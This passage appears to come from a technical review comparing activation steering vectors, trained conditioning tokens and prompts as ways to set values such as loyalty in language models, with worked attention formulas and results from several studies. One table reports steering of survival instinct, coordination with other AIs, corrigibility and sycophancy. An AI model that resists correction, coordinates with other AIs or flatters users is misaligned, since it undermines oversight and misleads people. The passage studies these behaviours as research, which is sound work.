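ρ = α / r

The vector here has length one, and r is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, which they measured on 10,000 web documents. They kept ρ between −0.2 and 0.2, where MMLU scores fell by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models they checked. In the two-dimensional example, the software adds a step of length 1.12 to an activation of length 2.06. If 2.06 were typical of the layer, ρ would be 1.12/2.06, or about 0.54, far outside that range.

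### What the first vectors changed

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, none of which is one of Schwartz's values. They include corrigibility (accepting correction), myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth). Each vector came from 290 to 1,000 pairs. The input-side comparison was a system prompt that asked for the behaviour. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 new questions:

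| Behaviour | No control | Vector (coefficient 1) | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

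The vector beat the prompt on four behaviours and lost on three, and using both together worked best on five. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer. Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts but acknowledge that there may be better ones, so the table is weak evidence that vectors are stronger than prompts in general.

A steering vector can also change a model's multiple-choice answers without changing what it writes. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered in its own words, GPT-4's ratings rose from 2.82 to 4.70 out of 10 for corrigibility and from 1.65 to 4.38 for myopic reward. The refusal rating stayed at 4.62, although the same vector had raised the probability of the refusing option from 0.74 to 0.89 in the multiple-choice test. The operator would therefore need to test a loyalty vector on written advice. Even if a vector has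 the intended effect on average, it can fail or have the opposite effect on individual questions.

### Moral foundations as directions

Steering with a single vector assumes that the model represents a value as a direction in its activations. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption for the five original moral foundations in 14 models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they collected just over 200 one-sentence scenarios, partly from an existing set and partly from a language model. They recorded the activation at each scenario's last token and subtracted the mean activation for a contrasting set of scenarios, such as breaches of ordinary social norms.

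These scenarios were not matched pairs, so the vectors could also reflect other differences, such as length in the example above. Loyalty scenarios averaged 14.7 words, compared with 11.9 for social-norm scenarios, and were more positive in tone. Yu and colleagues found no single emotional tone common to all five foundations, but the loyalty vector may still partly reflect length and positive tone.

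They first used the vectors as probes, which measure activations without changing them. They took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and calculated how far each post's activation lay along the matching vector. At the best layer, posts about a foundation scored higher on average than social-norm posts, for all five foundations and all seven models without instruction tuning. But the groups overlapped heavily. In the median model, a random post about loyalty outscored a random social-norm post only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Authority had the clearest separation, at 61%.

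The foundations are also less distinct than the paper's summary suggests. Sanctity was clearly separate from the others in 12 of the 14 models, but loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. A loyalty vector might therefore also make the chatbot more deferential to authority, which could lead it to favour the employer over the friend.

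Probes can't establish whether a model uses the information they detect. The activations might contain a loyalty direction that has no effect on the model's answers. To test this, Yu and colleagues added each vector at seven strengths (one of them zero) while the model answered a moral questionnaire. They calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the five possible answers:

expected rating = Σₖ k · p(k), for k = 1 to 5

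In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for the matching foundation rose roughly in proportion to ρ. This adds evidence that these directions can affect answers. But Yu and colleagues searched every layer for one with a strong and nearly linear response, so a layer chosen in advance would probably do worse. The effect also varied in size. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same amount of steering moved the loyalty rating about a third as far as the care rating, and the authority rating about a sixth as far.

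A vector could also raise the matching ratings by making the model agree with every statement, but a further experiment by Yu and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They built a vector that runs from authority to care and tested it on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, after correcting for any general tendency to give high or low ratings. The theory predicts that universalism and benevolence should rise while tradition and conformity fall. Across the 14 models and six related scores, 76% of the shifts had the predicted sign. All six shifts did in each of the four versions of Llama, but none did in the Mistral model without instruction tuning. Because two of the scores combine several values, the scores overlap and provide fewer than six independent tests per model. All the measurements come from the probabilities of questionnaire answers, so they don't show that the vectors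 would change written advice.

Yu and colleagues also built vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each foundation, they added together the ten features most similar to the mean-difference vector. The sum had a larger effect than that vector in 17 of 20 comparisons.

### Learned directions and variable strengths

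The fixed mean-difference method computes a steering vector's direction by subtracting one mean activation from another, and uses the same coefficient for every input. The main variations are learning the vector by minimising a loss and adjusting the steering strength to the input.

A developer can train a steering vector without changing the model's weights. The developer can use gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model is likely to produce a target text, or until it behaves as if a written instruction were in its input. The developer can also train a classifier to separate activations for texts that express a value from activations for texts that reject it, then use the classifier's direction as the vector.

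Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, apply the classifier approach to Schwartz's ten values and vary the steering strength. Their method, ConVA, starts with 100 pairs of texts per value. When they simply asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against security, the positive ones were often about digital or financial matters and the negative ones about social policies. The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words, so a classifier could have learned the topic instead of the value.

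For the final data, GPT-4o wrote varied positive texts and then a negative version of each, which expressed the opposite value but kept the same situation and as much of the grammar as possible. The number of shared words rose from 3 to 17. Three people checked 200 of the texts across the ten values and judged 95% to 99% of them suitable.

For each value and layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that an activation e expresses the value:

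P(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Training the classifier sets its weights w and constant b. The steering vector is w divided by its norm, v = w/‖w‖. Unlike a mean difference, this direction also depends on how the activations spread around their means. The classifier would use text length if it predicted the label, so the controlled data matter here too.

The software then adds the smallest multiple of v that raises this probability to a threshold P₀:

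ε = [logit(P₀) − w · e − b] / ‖w‖

Here logit(P₀) = ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)), and ε is zero if the activation is already past the threshold. To continue the two-dimensional example, suppose that w = (2, 0), b = −4 and P₀ = 0.9, so that logit(P₀) is about 2.2:

| Activation before steering | P before steering | ε | Activation after ConVA | After adding a fixed (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.12 | 2.1 | (3.1, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
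| (2, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.1 | (3.1, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) |
| (3.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0 | (3.5, 0.5) | (4.5, 0.5) |

The fixed vector moves all three activations by the same amount, including the one that already expresses the value strongly. ConVA moves an activation only as far as necessary to reach the threshold.

ConVA also has a gate, a separate model that scores whether the user's question concerns the target value. If the score is below a cutoff, ConVA adds nothing. Otherwise it steers all token positions in every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate on test texts, except the last five layers, where steering tended to make the text less fluent. For Llama-2-7b-chat, P₀ ranged from 0.88 to 0.975 depending on the target value, and the gate's cutoff ranged from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement.

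Jin and colleagues tested each value on 100 open-ended questions and asked GPT-4o whether each answer gave priority to the value. On Llama-2-7b-chat they report an average relative improvement of 29.6%, with at least 97% of answers fluent for every value. Three people also rated 100 answers from each method:

| Method | Answers that prioritised the value | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 30–43% | 99–100% |
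| Contrastive activation addition | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The prompt described the model as having a high level of the value and included a one-line definition. This is a fairly weak instruction, and the experiment included no trained token. On other models, the average gains ranged from 13.8% to 98.5%. ConVA also worked about as well with a prompt to play someone who violates the target value.

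The gate preserved most of the model's general ability. On four MMLU subjects unrelated to the values, the unsteered model scored 0.476, ConVA with the gate scored 0.455, and ConVA without it scored 0.272, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. So varying the steering strength did not prevent the damage by itself, and the gate prevented most of it by switching the steering off. The gate does not protect ability in this way on questions that concern the value, which are the ones the operator cares about.

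The success rate counts each answer as either a success or a failure, so it measures whether ConVA can make a value prevail, but not whether it can make the model express that value moderately. Results were weaker for power than for other values. The learned vectors also didn't fully match Schwartz's circle, since security and self-direction had similar directions in Llama-2-7b-chat even though the theory treats them as opposed.

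It is also unclear which part of ConVA accounts for its results. ConVA differs from contrastive activation addition in its direction, strength and gate, and in the number of layers it steers. Jin and colleagues found that success rates fell when they replaced the controlled data, but they did not test ConVA's classifier directions with a fixed coefficient.

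## What a token and a vector each do inside the network

Steering adds the same loyalty vector to the residual stream for every question, unless a method such as ConVA adjusts it. The effect of a conditioning token depends on the other tokens and on how strongly each position attends to it.

### One extra token in one attention head

Consider one attention head at one position, with query q. The key kⱼ of each token j gives it an unnormalised weight aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d), and the head copies content from the token in the form of a value vector vⱼ. (The name has nothing to do with values such as loyalty.) The head's output is a weighted average:

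old output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

Suppose the operator adds a conditioning token with weight a_c and value vector v_c, and all the other keys and values stay the same. Each sum gains one term:

new output = (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + a_c v_c) / (Σⱼ aⱼ + a_c)

Let w = a_c / (Σⱼ aⱼ + a_c), which is the conditioning token's share of the head's attention. The formula then simplifies to

new output = (1 − w) × old output + w × v_c

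Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, credit this identity to earlier work and give a version for several added tokens, where w is the tokens' combined share of the attention and v_c is the attention-weighted average of their value vectors.

The output changes by w × (v_c − old output), so the token pulls it towards v_c. In the two-dimensional example, where the first coordinate tracks loyalty and the second tracks length, a token with v_c = (4, 1) would have these effects:

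| Old output | Token's share w | New output | Change in loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (2, 1) | +2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | (0.4, 1) | +0.4 |
| (3, 1) | 0.5 | (3.5, 1) | +0.5 |
| (5, 1) | 0.5 | (4.5, 1) | −0.5 |

A steering vector of (1, 0) would add 1 to loyalty in every row. The token has a larger effect when the output is far from v_c and the head attends strongly to the token. In the last row, the token lowers loyalty because the output was already past v_c.

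This difference affects whether a developer can build the control into the model's weights. If a layer's MLP has a bias (a constant), adding the same vector at every position after that layer is equivalent to changing the bias. For tokens added to a standard head, Li and colleagues prove that with almost any choice of added keys and value vectors, no change to the head's own weights reproduces the effect, because w varies with the input.

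The token also reduces the head's attention to all the other tokens in the same proportion, multiplying each attention weight by 1 − w. If the head attended twice as much to "close friend" as to "stealing" before, it still does. This limits prefix-tuning, which trains extra key and value vectors for every layer while the model's weights stay frozen. Within one layer, a trained prefix can add content to a head's output, but it can't change how much the head attends to one of the user's words relative to another.

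### Dilution by a long context

The share w shrinks as the context grows. If the conditioning token's score q·k/√d exceeds the scores of n other tokens by s, and those n scores are all equal, then

w = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

For s = 5, eˢ is about 148, which gives the following shares:

| Other tokens n | Share w |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

With 1,000 other tokens, the token's score would have to exceed theirs by about 9.6 to bring its share back to 0.94. Putting ten copies of the token in the input would bring their combined share to 0.60.

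In practice the scores are unequal, and a few closely matching words can receive as much attention as hundreds of others. If a single word in the user's message matches the query as well as the conditioning token does, w can't exceed 0.5, however short the message is. In most current models the score also depends on how far apart the two positions are.

Steering software adds the same vector, αv, at each position it steers, whether the conversation has 10 tokens or 10,000. All else being equal, a conditioning token placed once at the start should therefore weaken sooner in a long conversation than a steering vector that the software keeps adding.

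### From one head to the whole model

The derivation covers one head and assumes that nothing else changes. A real layer has many heads, each with its own share w, and the MLP then transforms the result in ways that a weighted average doesn't describe.

The assumption also fails above the first layer that the token affects. If the token comes before the user's message, it changes the representations of the user's words in that layer, and the next layer computes its queries, keys and value vectors from the changed representations. A head in the next layer can then attend more to "close friend" and less to "stealing". Li and colleagues therefore limit the rule about equal proportions to a single layer, and they cite a proof that a pretrained transformer with a trained prefix can be a universal approximator, able to match a very broad class of functions as closely as desired. The limit on prefix-tuning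 within a layer therefore doesn't show that a prefix can't give the whole network a particular value.

A learned input embedding is more restricted than a prefix because it sets only the starting vector, and the frozen weights determine the keys and value vectors in every layer. Prefix-tuning sets those directly. If the token comes first in a model that reads from left to right, it can't attend to the user's words, so its keys and value vectors are the same for every question and only the share w varies. Li and colleagues prove that a trained prefix can reproduce any such token exactly, as long as the user's words keep the same positions. They also use a small example with one layer and one token to show that a learned token can't always reproduce a prefix.

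A token placed after the user's message attends to that message, so from the second layer on, its key and value vectors depend on what the user wrote. In principle, the same "more loyalty" token could then contribute different content when the message is about a tip jar than when it is about a stabbing.

For a trained-in code, the developer also changes the weights that compute the queries, keys and value vectors. Training can make heads score the code further above other tokens, which would offset some of the dilution, and it can make later layers use the code's content. The formula still describes how adding the code changes one head's output in the trained model. But the "old output" now comes from the trained model, so the formula no longer measures the full difference from the base model.

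### Settings that leave the model unchanged

A steering coefficient of 0 adds nothing to the residual stream, so the model computes exactly what it would without the vector. A small coefficient makes a small change, so the operator can approach the original behaviour gradually.

An added token has no setting like this. Even a token whose key and value vectors were all zeros would change the output. Its score would be 0, so next to ten other tokens with scores of 0, it would take 1/11 of the attention and shrink the head's output by about 9%. Li and colleagues prove more generally that no prefix leaves a standard attention head's output unchanged for all inputs, as long as the head can pass on any information.

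A single token can't leave the output unchanged for every input. The exponential function is always positive, so w is greater than 0, and by the formula the output stays the same only if v_c equals the old output. If the input contains just one other token, the old output is that token's value vector. Different inputs have different value vectors, so a fixed v_c can't equal all of them.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

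- It concerns exact equality. A token whose score is 20 below ten equal scores takes a share of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a computer's rounding could erase the difference.
- It covers one head. It doesn't rule out that the effects of several heads cancel, though there is no reason to expect that for every input.
- It excludes heads with an extra place for attention to go, such as a learned "sink".
- For several added tokens, the simplest proof lets the input be any vector, however large. Real models normalise their inputs, so this case is more of an idealisation than the case of one token.

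The source is a technical report that its authors wrote with Claude and checked mostly with AI referees. It has not gone through journal or conference review, but the one-token case is easy to check by hand.

The operator can switch off a learned input embedding by leaving it out, which restores the base model because the other weights never changed. However, the embedding has no setting between "absent" and "present" that approaches the base model as smoothly as a steering vector with a small coefficient does. Leaving out a trained-in code doesn't restore the base model, because the developer has changed the weights, so the model behaves however it learned to behave on inputs without a code.

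One method, LLaMA-Adapter, gives trained tokens a neutral setting by changing how the head combines them. It computes the attention to the added tokens separately and multiplies the result by a gate g:

new output = old output + tanh(g) × output from the added tokens

At g = 0, the second term disappears. The added tokens also take no attention away from the user's words, so their contribution resembles a steering vector whose direction can depend on the query.

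### Context as evidence, steering as a prior

The attention formula describes one step of the computation, whereas *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour. The paper treats a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. In this account, context supplies evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the belief before any evidence.

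Bayes' rule is simplest in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the concept, because independent pieces of evidence add to the prior. Suppose the log odds equal u·h plus a constant, where h is an activation, as they do for ConVA's classifier. Adding αv to h then shifts the log odds by α(u·v). This shift is the same for every input, as it is when the prior changes.

Examples in the context add evidence, but each new one adds less than the one before. After N examples, the full model is

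log odds = b + aα + γN^(1−δ)

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, α is the steering coefficient, and a measures how strongly steering works. The constants γ and δ determine how fast evidence builds up and how quickly the returns diminish. For an invented case with b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Steering coefficient | Examples needed for an even chance | Probability after 9 examples |
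|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 |

The effects of the two controls add in log odds, but the probability can change abruptly. After nine examples, raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. After 100 examples, the same change would move it only from 0.998 to nearly 1.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the account, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five sets of 1,000 questions. Each set was built around a persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement, and "Yes" fits the persona for half of the questions in each set. The context was an ordinary prompt with no trained token, containing up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona. The steering vectors came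 from contrastive activation addition.

They fitted the four constants to average probabilities for some steering strengths and predicted the results for the strengths they had left out. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measurements across the five sets. The formula also predicted how many examples would bring the model to an even chance at each strength, with a correlation of 0.97. They found similar patterns in tests with personas that the model adopts more readily, and in a task where the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news.

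This is good evidence that examples and steering combine as the formula describes, within a certain range. The formula was fitted separately for each persona, so the test shows that it can fill in results for missing steering strengths, but not that it can predict how a new persona will behave. It describes averages over many questions, and individual answers vary more. The linear effect of steering broke down at high strengths, and on a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A high correlation also doesn't show that the model literally stores a prior and updates it, because any mechanism that adds two effects before the final conversion to probabilities could produce the same curves.

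Bayes' rule implies that a perfectly trained token adds a constant to the log odds of an honest reply, as steering does in this account, if the labeller's error rate is the same for every question. The labeller in the earlier example, who is right 90% of the time, is nine times as likely to attach the "honest" label to an honest reply as to any other. The token therefore multiplies the odds of an honest reply by 9, which adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log odds, whether honest replies made up 60% of the data or 10%.

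A real token may not reach this ideal, because its share of attention varies with the context. In the formula, irrelevant text doesn't change the constant steering term, but a user who keeps supplying evidence for the other side can eventually outweigh it. Three outraged paragraphs about the friend could therefore weaken a loyalty token both by taking attention away from it and by arguing against loyalty, while only the arguments would directly weaken the effect of a loyalty vector.

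### When a vector can copy a token

Context and steering can have the same effect on a single attention head, although the Bayesian account treats them as separate terms. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under mild conditions, adding a suitable vector r to an existing token changes the head's output exactly as adding a token to the prompt would.

The idea is to change one token so that it has the same effect on the head's output as two. Suppose the last word of the user's message has an unnormalised weight of 1 and a value vector of (0, 1), and the prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value vector of (4, 1). Together they would contribute a total weight of 4 and a weighted average value vector of (3, 1). If r gives the last word this weight and value vector, the head's output will be the same as with the prompt token.

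A single vector has to make both changes. One component moves the word's residual stream part of the way towards that of the prompt token, which puts the value vector in the right place. The other corrects the attention weight, so it needs a direction that changes the key but not the value vector. The theorem assumes that such a direction exists and that the change in the key alters its dot product with the query. This is plausible, because a head's value vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so most directions in the stream don't affect them.

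However, r depends on the query. The same r also works for other queries that would give the relevant keys the same relative scores, and outside this set the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Lengthening the prompt or steering more positions adds keys, which tends to shrink the set of queries for which one vector works.

Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes normalisation and position information that the proofs leave out. They fitted a vector to match a four-token prompt for one query, then moved the query. The error was very small at first and grew as the query moved further from its starting point. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered positions.

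Zhu and Zhu also report that the vectors they constructed correlate highly with ordinary difference-in-means vectors. This suggests that contrastive vectors may already capture part of what a prompt does, although vectors with similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects. The theorem covers only a single head at a single layer. A prompt token affects many heads across all the layers above it, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that one vector added at one layer can match all of these effects at once.

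### Steering one token or a few

If steering can work like a prompt, the software may not need to keep adding the vector throughout the answer. Zhu and Zhu tested this with "prefix steering", which adds the vector at only one or a few tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. The vector can then affect later positions only indirectly, through attention to the steered tokens, whose keys and value vectors have changed in the layers above, and through the words the model has already written.

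The tests covered four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. None of the tasks involves a trade-off between values, and the input-side method used for comparison was a plain-language prompt.

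The effect may last because steering changes the first word of the answer, and the model then continues from that word. In one example, after steering at the last prompt token alone, the model began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse, which is the natural way to continue. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way, because the model first works through the problem and formats its answer only at the end.

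Zhu and Zhu suggest that the vector may change an internal state that persists, or that the generated text may carry the vector's effect forward. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two. A researcher could test this by keeping the generated words, recomputing the earlier activations without the vector, and checking whether the effect on the rest of the answer remains.

A larger coefficient can partly make up for steering fewer tokens. If the software adds λr at several positions, the best single-position substitute is approximately βr, with

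β = λ × (total attention weight on the steered positions) / (attention weight on the chosen position)

For example, with 128 equally weighted positions and λ = 0.1, β would be 12.8. Of the strengths Zhu and Zhu tried, the one predicted by this formula matched the attention output of full steering most closely on average. That strength may not produce the best behaviour, because a close match to full steering may also copy its side effects.

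In these tests, prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering did better on refusals and on giving the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box their answers in mathematics, so a prompt asking for plain text has to overcome that tendency. If this explanation is right, a loyalty vector might have an advantage over a prompt when the model has a strong tendency to report the friend, but one pair of formatting tasks is weak evidence for that.

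The results show that steering can act through the context, as a prompt does. As Zhu and Zhu acknowledge, the results don't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent when a model writes freely.

### Imitating prompts with vectors, and vectors with text

Another way to test the link is to design one control to copy the other. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) develops activation steering that mimics prompting. Zhu and Zhu cite it among several comparisons in which prompts remained a strong baseline and could balance control and text quality better than common steering methods.

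An intervention that imitates a prompt well shows that some change to the activations can have a similar effect, but not that one fixed vector is enough. Under the attention formula, the prompt's contribution differs from one position to the next, so a close imitation would generally need to vary its strength, and perhaps its direction, across positions.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, works in the other direction and looks for text that has the effect of a given vector. The thesis first builds a difference-in-means vector for answering in German, from pairs of German and English texts. The software adds this vector at fixed positions between the user's message and the model's answer and records the resulting activations as a target. It then searches for a suffix s, a string of tokens at the end of the user's message, that makes the activations at those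 positions as close to the target as possible without any steering:

loss(s) = Σ over layers and positions of ‖activation with s − target activation‖²

The search covers four layers at once. It repeatedly replaces single tokens in the suffix, using gradients to find promising replacements, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

For German, the suffix reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly and also worked well on other questions and models. The models were small, with up to about four billion parameters. The match was weaker for a vector that affects whether a model refuses requests. Akar concludes that how well text can reproduce a vector's effect depends on the concept.

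German is a favourable case, because an ordinary instruction can already make a model answer in German. The experiment also matches activations at only a few positions before the answer begins. Its success fits the prefix steering results, in which an early change was often enough to direct what followed. But two controls can lead to the same kind of answer while having different effects at some layers and positions, and the search doesn't test for such differences.

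Akar also tries replacing the words of the suffix with continuous embeddings and adjusting them by gradient descent. Like the embeddings that Radevski and colleagues trained, these are learned inputs, but they are trained to reproduce a steering vector rather than an instruction. A developer could use the same procedure to turn a loyalty vector into a loyalty token, although Akar didn't test values of that kind.

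## Precision: getting the requested amount of a value

An operator who can make the chatbot more loyal may still be unable to make it slightly more loyal. Precision depends on a control's calibration, which is how closely the measured amount matches the requested amount, and its resolution, which is how finely the operator can set it. A steering coefficient has finer resolution than a set of five tokens because it can take any value, while the tokens allow only five settings. But fine resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, point out that it is unclear how large the coefficient must be to have an effect and how large it can get before side effects appear, and that the resulting degree of the target perspective can be unpredictable.

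### Coarse steps and shifting scales

Suppose the operator has five loyalty tokens, each covering a fifth of a scale from 0 to 1, and a model that obeys them perfectly, always hitting the middle of the bin. A request for 0.37 falls in the bin from 0.2 to 0.4, so the answer scores 0.3, an error of 0.07. If requests are spread evenly over the scale, the error ranges evenly from 0 to 0.1 and averages 0.05. With n tokens the mean error is 1/(4n), so using ten tokens would halve it.

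A vector has no rounding error, but the same coefficient can produce different amounts on different prompts. Suppose the probability of loyal advice follows a logistic curve, as in Bigelow and colleagues' account:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + aα))

Here b is the prompt's starting log odds, and aα is the amount that steering adds to them. If two prompts have b = −3 and b = 1, and the coefficient makes aα = 1, the log odds become −2 and 2, so the probability of loyal advice is 0.12 on the first prompt and 0.88 on the second. To bring both to 0.5, the operator would need aα = 3 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, so no single coefficient works for both.

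Averaging over prompts can hide this completely. If half the prompts are of each kind, the average is 0.5, so the control looks perfectly calibrated for a request of 0.5 even though it is off by 0.38 on every prompt.

In principle, tokens that name a level are better than steering vectors at producing the requested amount of a value. If the labeller attaches "loyalty 3" only to replies at that level, then by Bayes' rule only those replies are probable after the token, whatever advice the question would otherwise favour. Training therefore ties the setting to a measured amount, which the usual method for making a steering vector does not do. This advantage depends on accurate labels, enough replies at each level, and a model that learns to follow the tokens. Guo and colleagues' honesty token moved the measured score by only about half a point after the first training stage, so a token with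 a level in its name can still be badly calibrated.

### Strengths between the tokens

The simplest way to give tokens more than a few fixed levels is to write the strength as a number in ordinary text, as SteerLM does. A model trained on "35" and "40" may also respond sensibly to "37", though the training loss doesn't guarantee this.

Another way is to mix the embeddings of two tokens. With one token for low loyalty and one for high loyalty, the software can feed in

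e(t) = (1 − t) · e_low + t · e_high

and move t smoothly from 0 to 1. The input then changes evenly, but the effect generally doesn't, because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores. Imagine one attention head with ten other tokens, each with a weight of 1 and nothing to contribute on loyalty. The low token has a score of 0 and a loyalty content of 0, and the high token has a score of 4 and a loyalty content of 4. The high token takes 85% of the attention and brings the output to 3.4. Halfway between the two, the score is 2 and the content is 2, so the mixed token takes 42% of the attention and brings the output to 0.85. Half of the embedding gives a quarter of the effect. (The example leaves out the normalisation in real models.) A developer can reduce the problem by using mixed embeddings during training too, with t set by each reply's loyalty score, so that the model learns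 what the points in between should mean.

Classifier-free guidance leaves the token c alone and scales the difference between the predictions with and without it. For the next word y, the formula is

log p_γ(y) = log p(y | x) + γ · [log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)] + constant

Here x is the text so far, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. At γ = 0 the token has no effect, and at γ = 1 it has its ordinary effect. Values in between weaken it, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values push the answer the other way. Bayes' rule turns the formula into

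p_γ(y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(c | x, y)^γ

so γ acts as a power on the labeller's judgement. The labeller in the earlier example multiplies the odds of an honest reply by 9, and guidance multiplies them by 9^γ:

| γ | Probability of an honest reply, starting from 0.60 | Starting from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These figures are only approximate for whole replies, because the software applies guidance one word at a time. They still show that a trained token's effect can be adjusted continuously, but that, as with a steering coefficient, the same setting can give different results on different questions. A γ of 0.5 produces an honest reply 82% of the time on one question and 25% of the time on another.

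### What a percentage asks for

A number in the input can stand for an amount of a value or for its weight against other values, and the two behave differently. SteerLM's levels are amounts. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use weights. They put a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of the question, followed by a description of each objective. The prefix is ordinary text, but it works as a trained-in code, because Lee and colleagues train Llama-2-7B to respond to it through reinforcement learning. Separate reward models score each reply for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the training reward is

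r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the two percentages in the prefix.

Even a model that maximised this reward perfectly would not turn a request for 80% harmlessness into an 80% share of harmlessness. Suppose it has three possible replies to a risky question. A refusal scores 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, a full answer scores 0 and 1, and a cautious answer scores 0.7 on both. The cautious answer's weighted score is 0.7 whatever the weights, so the model chooses it whenever neither weight exceeds 0.7. Requests for 35% and 65% harmlessness therefore get the same reply. If the cautious answer scored only 0.4 on both, the model would never choose it and would switch from the full answer to the refusal at 50%.

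Lee and colleagues tested 11 weightings, from all of one objective to all of the other, and plotted the average rewards. They judged the results by their Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where one objective can improve only if the other gets worse. Their method produced the best front on most tasks. This is evidence of good trade-offs across a wide range, but they did not report how far the measured amounts were from the requested ones. In one example, the model was asked which animals to hunt for fun. It listed some when the prefix specified only helpfulness, added advice about local laws and licences when helpfulness and harmlessness were at 50% each, and refused to answer at 100% harmlessness.

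The range also depends on which percentages are used in training. When most of the training requests were close to 50/50, the model covered a good range between harmlessness and helpfulness, but its range between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Training on percentages closer to the extremes restored it. Lee and colleagues therefore adjust the mix during training towards the weightings that the model currently handles worst. They also tested a trained model on a pair of objectives it had not been trained on, changing only the prefix. Its answers covered a range four to five times as wide as those of the base model without this training. Both models received the same prefix, so the difference came from training, which supports distinguishing prompts from trained-in codes.

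### Trained tokens and vectors on the same models

The most direct comparison of the two controls is for sentiment, a simpler property than a value. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) had models replace one sentence in a short story or an online review with a sentence of a given sentiment, from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). To make the training data, they scored every sentence with VADER, a rule-based sentiment program, rounded the score to the nearest 0.1, and put a token for that score in front of the sentence.

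Masoudian and colleagues compared several controls on the same small models. In one version of fine-tuning, the instruction gave the target as a written number. In another, the model received the sentiment tokens, which makes them trained-in codes. For steering, they used contrastive activation addition with a multiplier that varied with the target. They measured the mean gap between the target and VADER's score for the new sentence, and the correlation between the two. The results for models trained and tested on stories were:

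| Control | Gemma2-2B: error | Gemma2-2B: correlation | Llama 3.2 3B: error | Llama 3.2 3B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned on written numbers | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on sentiment tokens | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Steering vector | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

If the targets covered the scale evenly, always writing a neutral sentence would give a mean error of 0.5. Steering did no better than that, even though its multiplier is continuous. The tokens had only 21 fixed levels but did much better, with a mean error of 0.21. Rounding to steps of 0.1 adds at most 0.025 to the mean error, so nearly all of the tokens' error came from the model's output not matching the requested level, and adding more tokens would hardly have helped.

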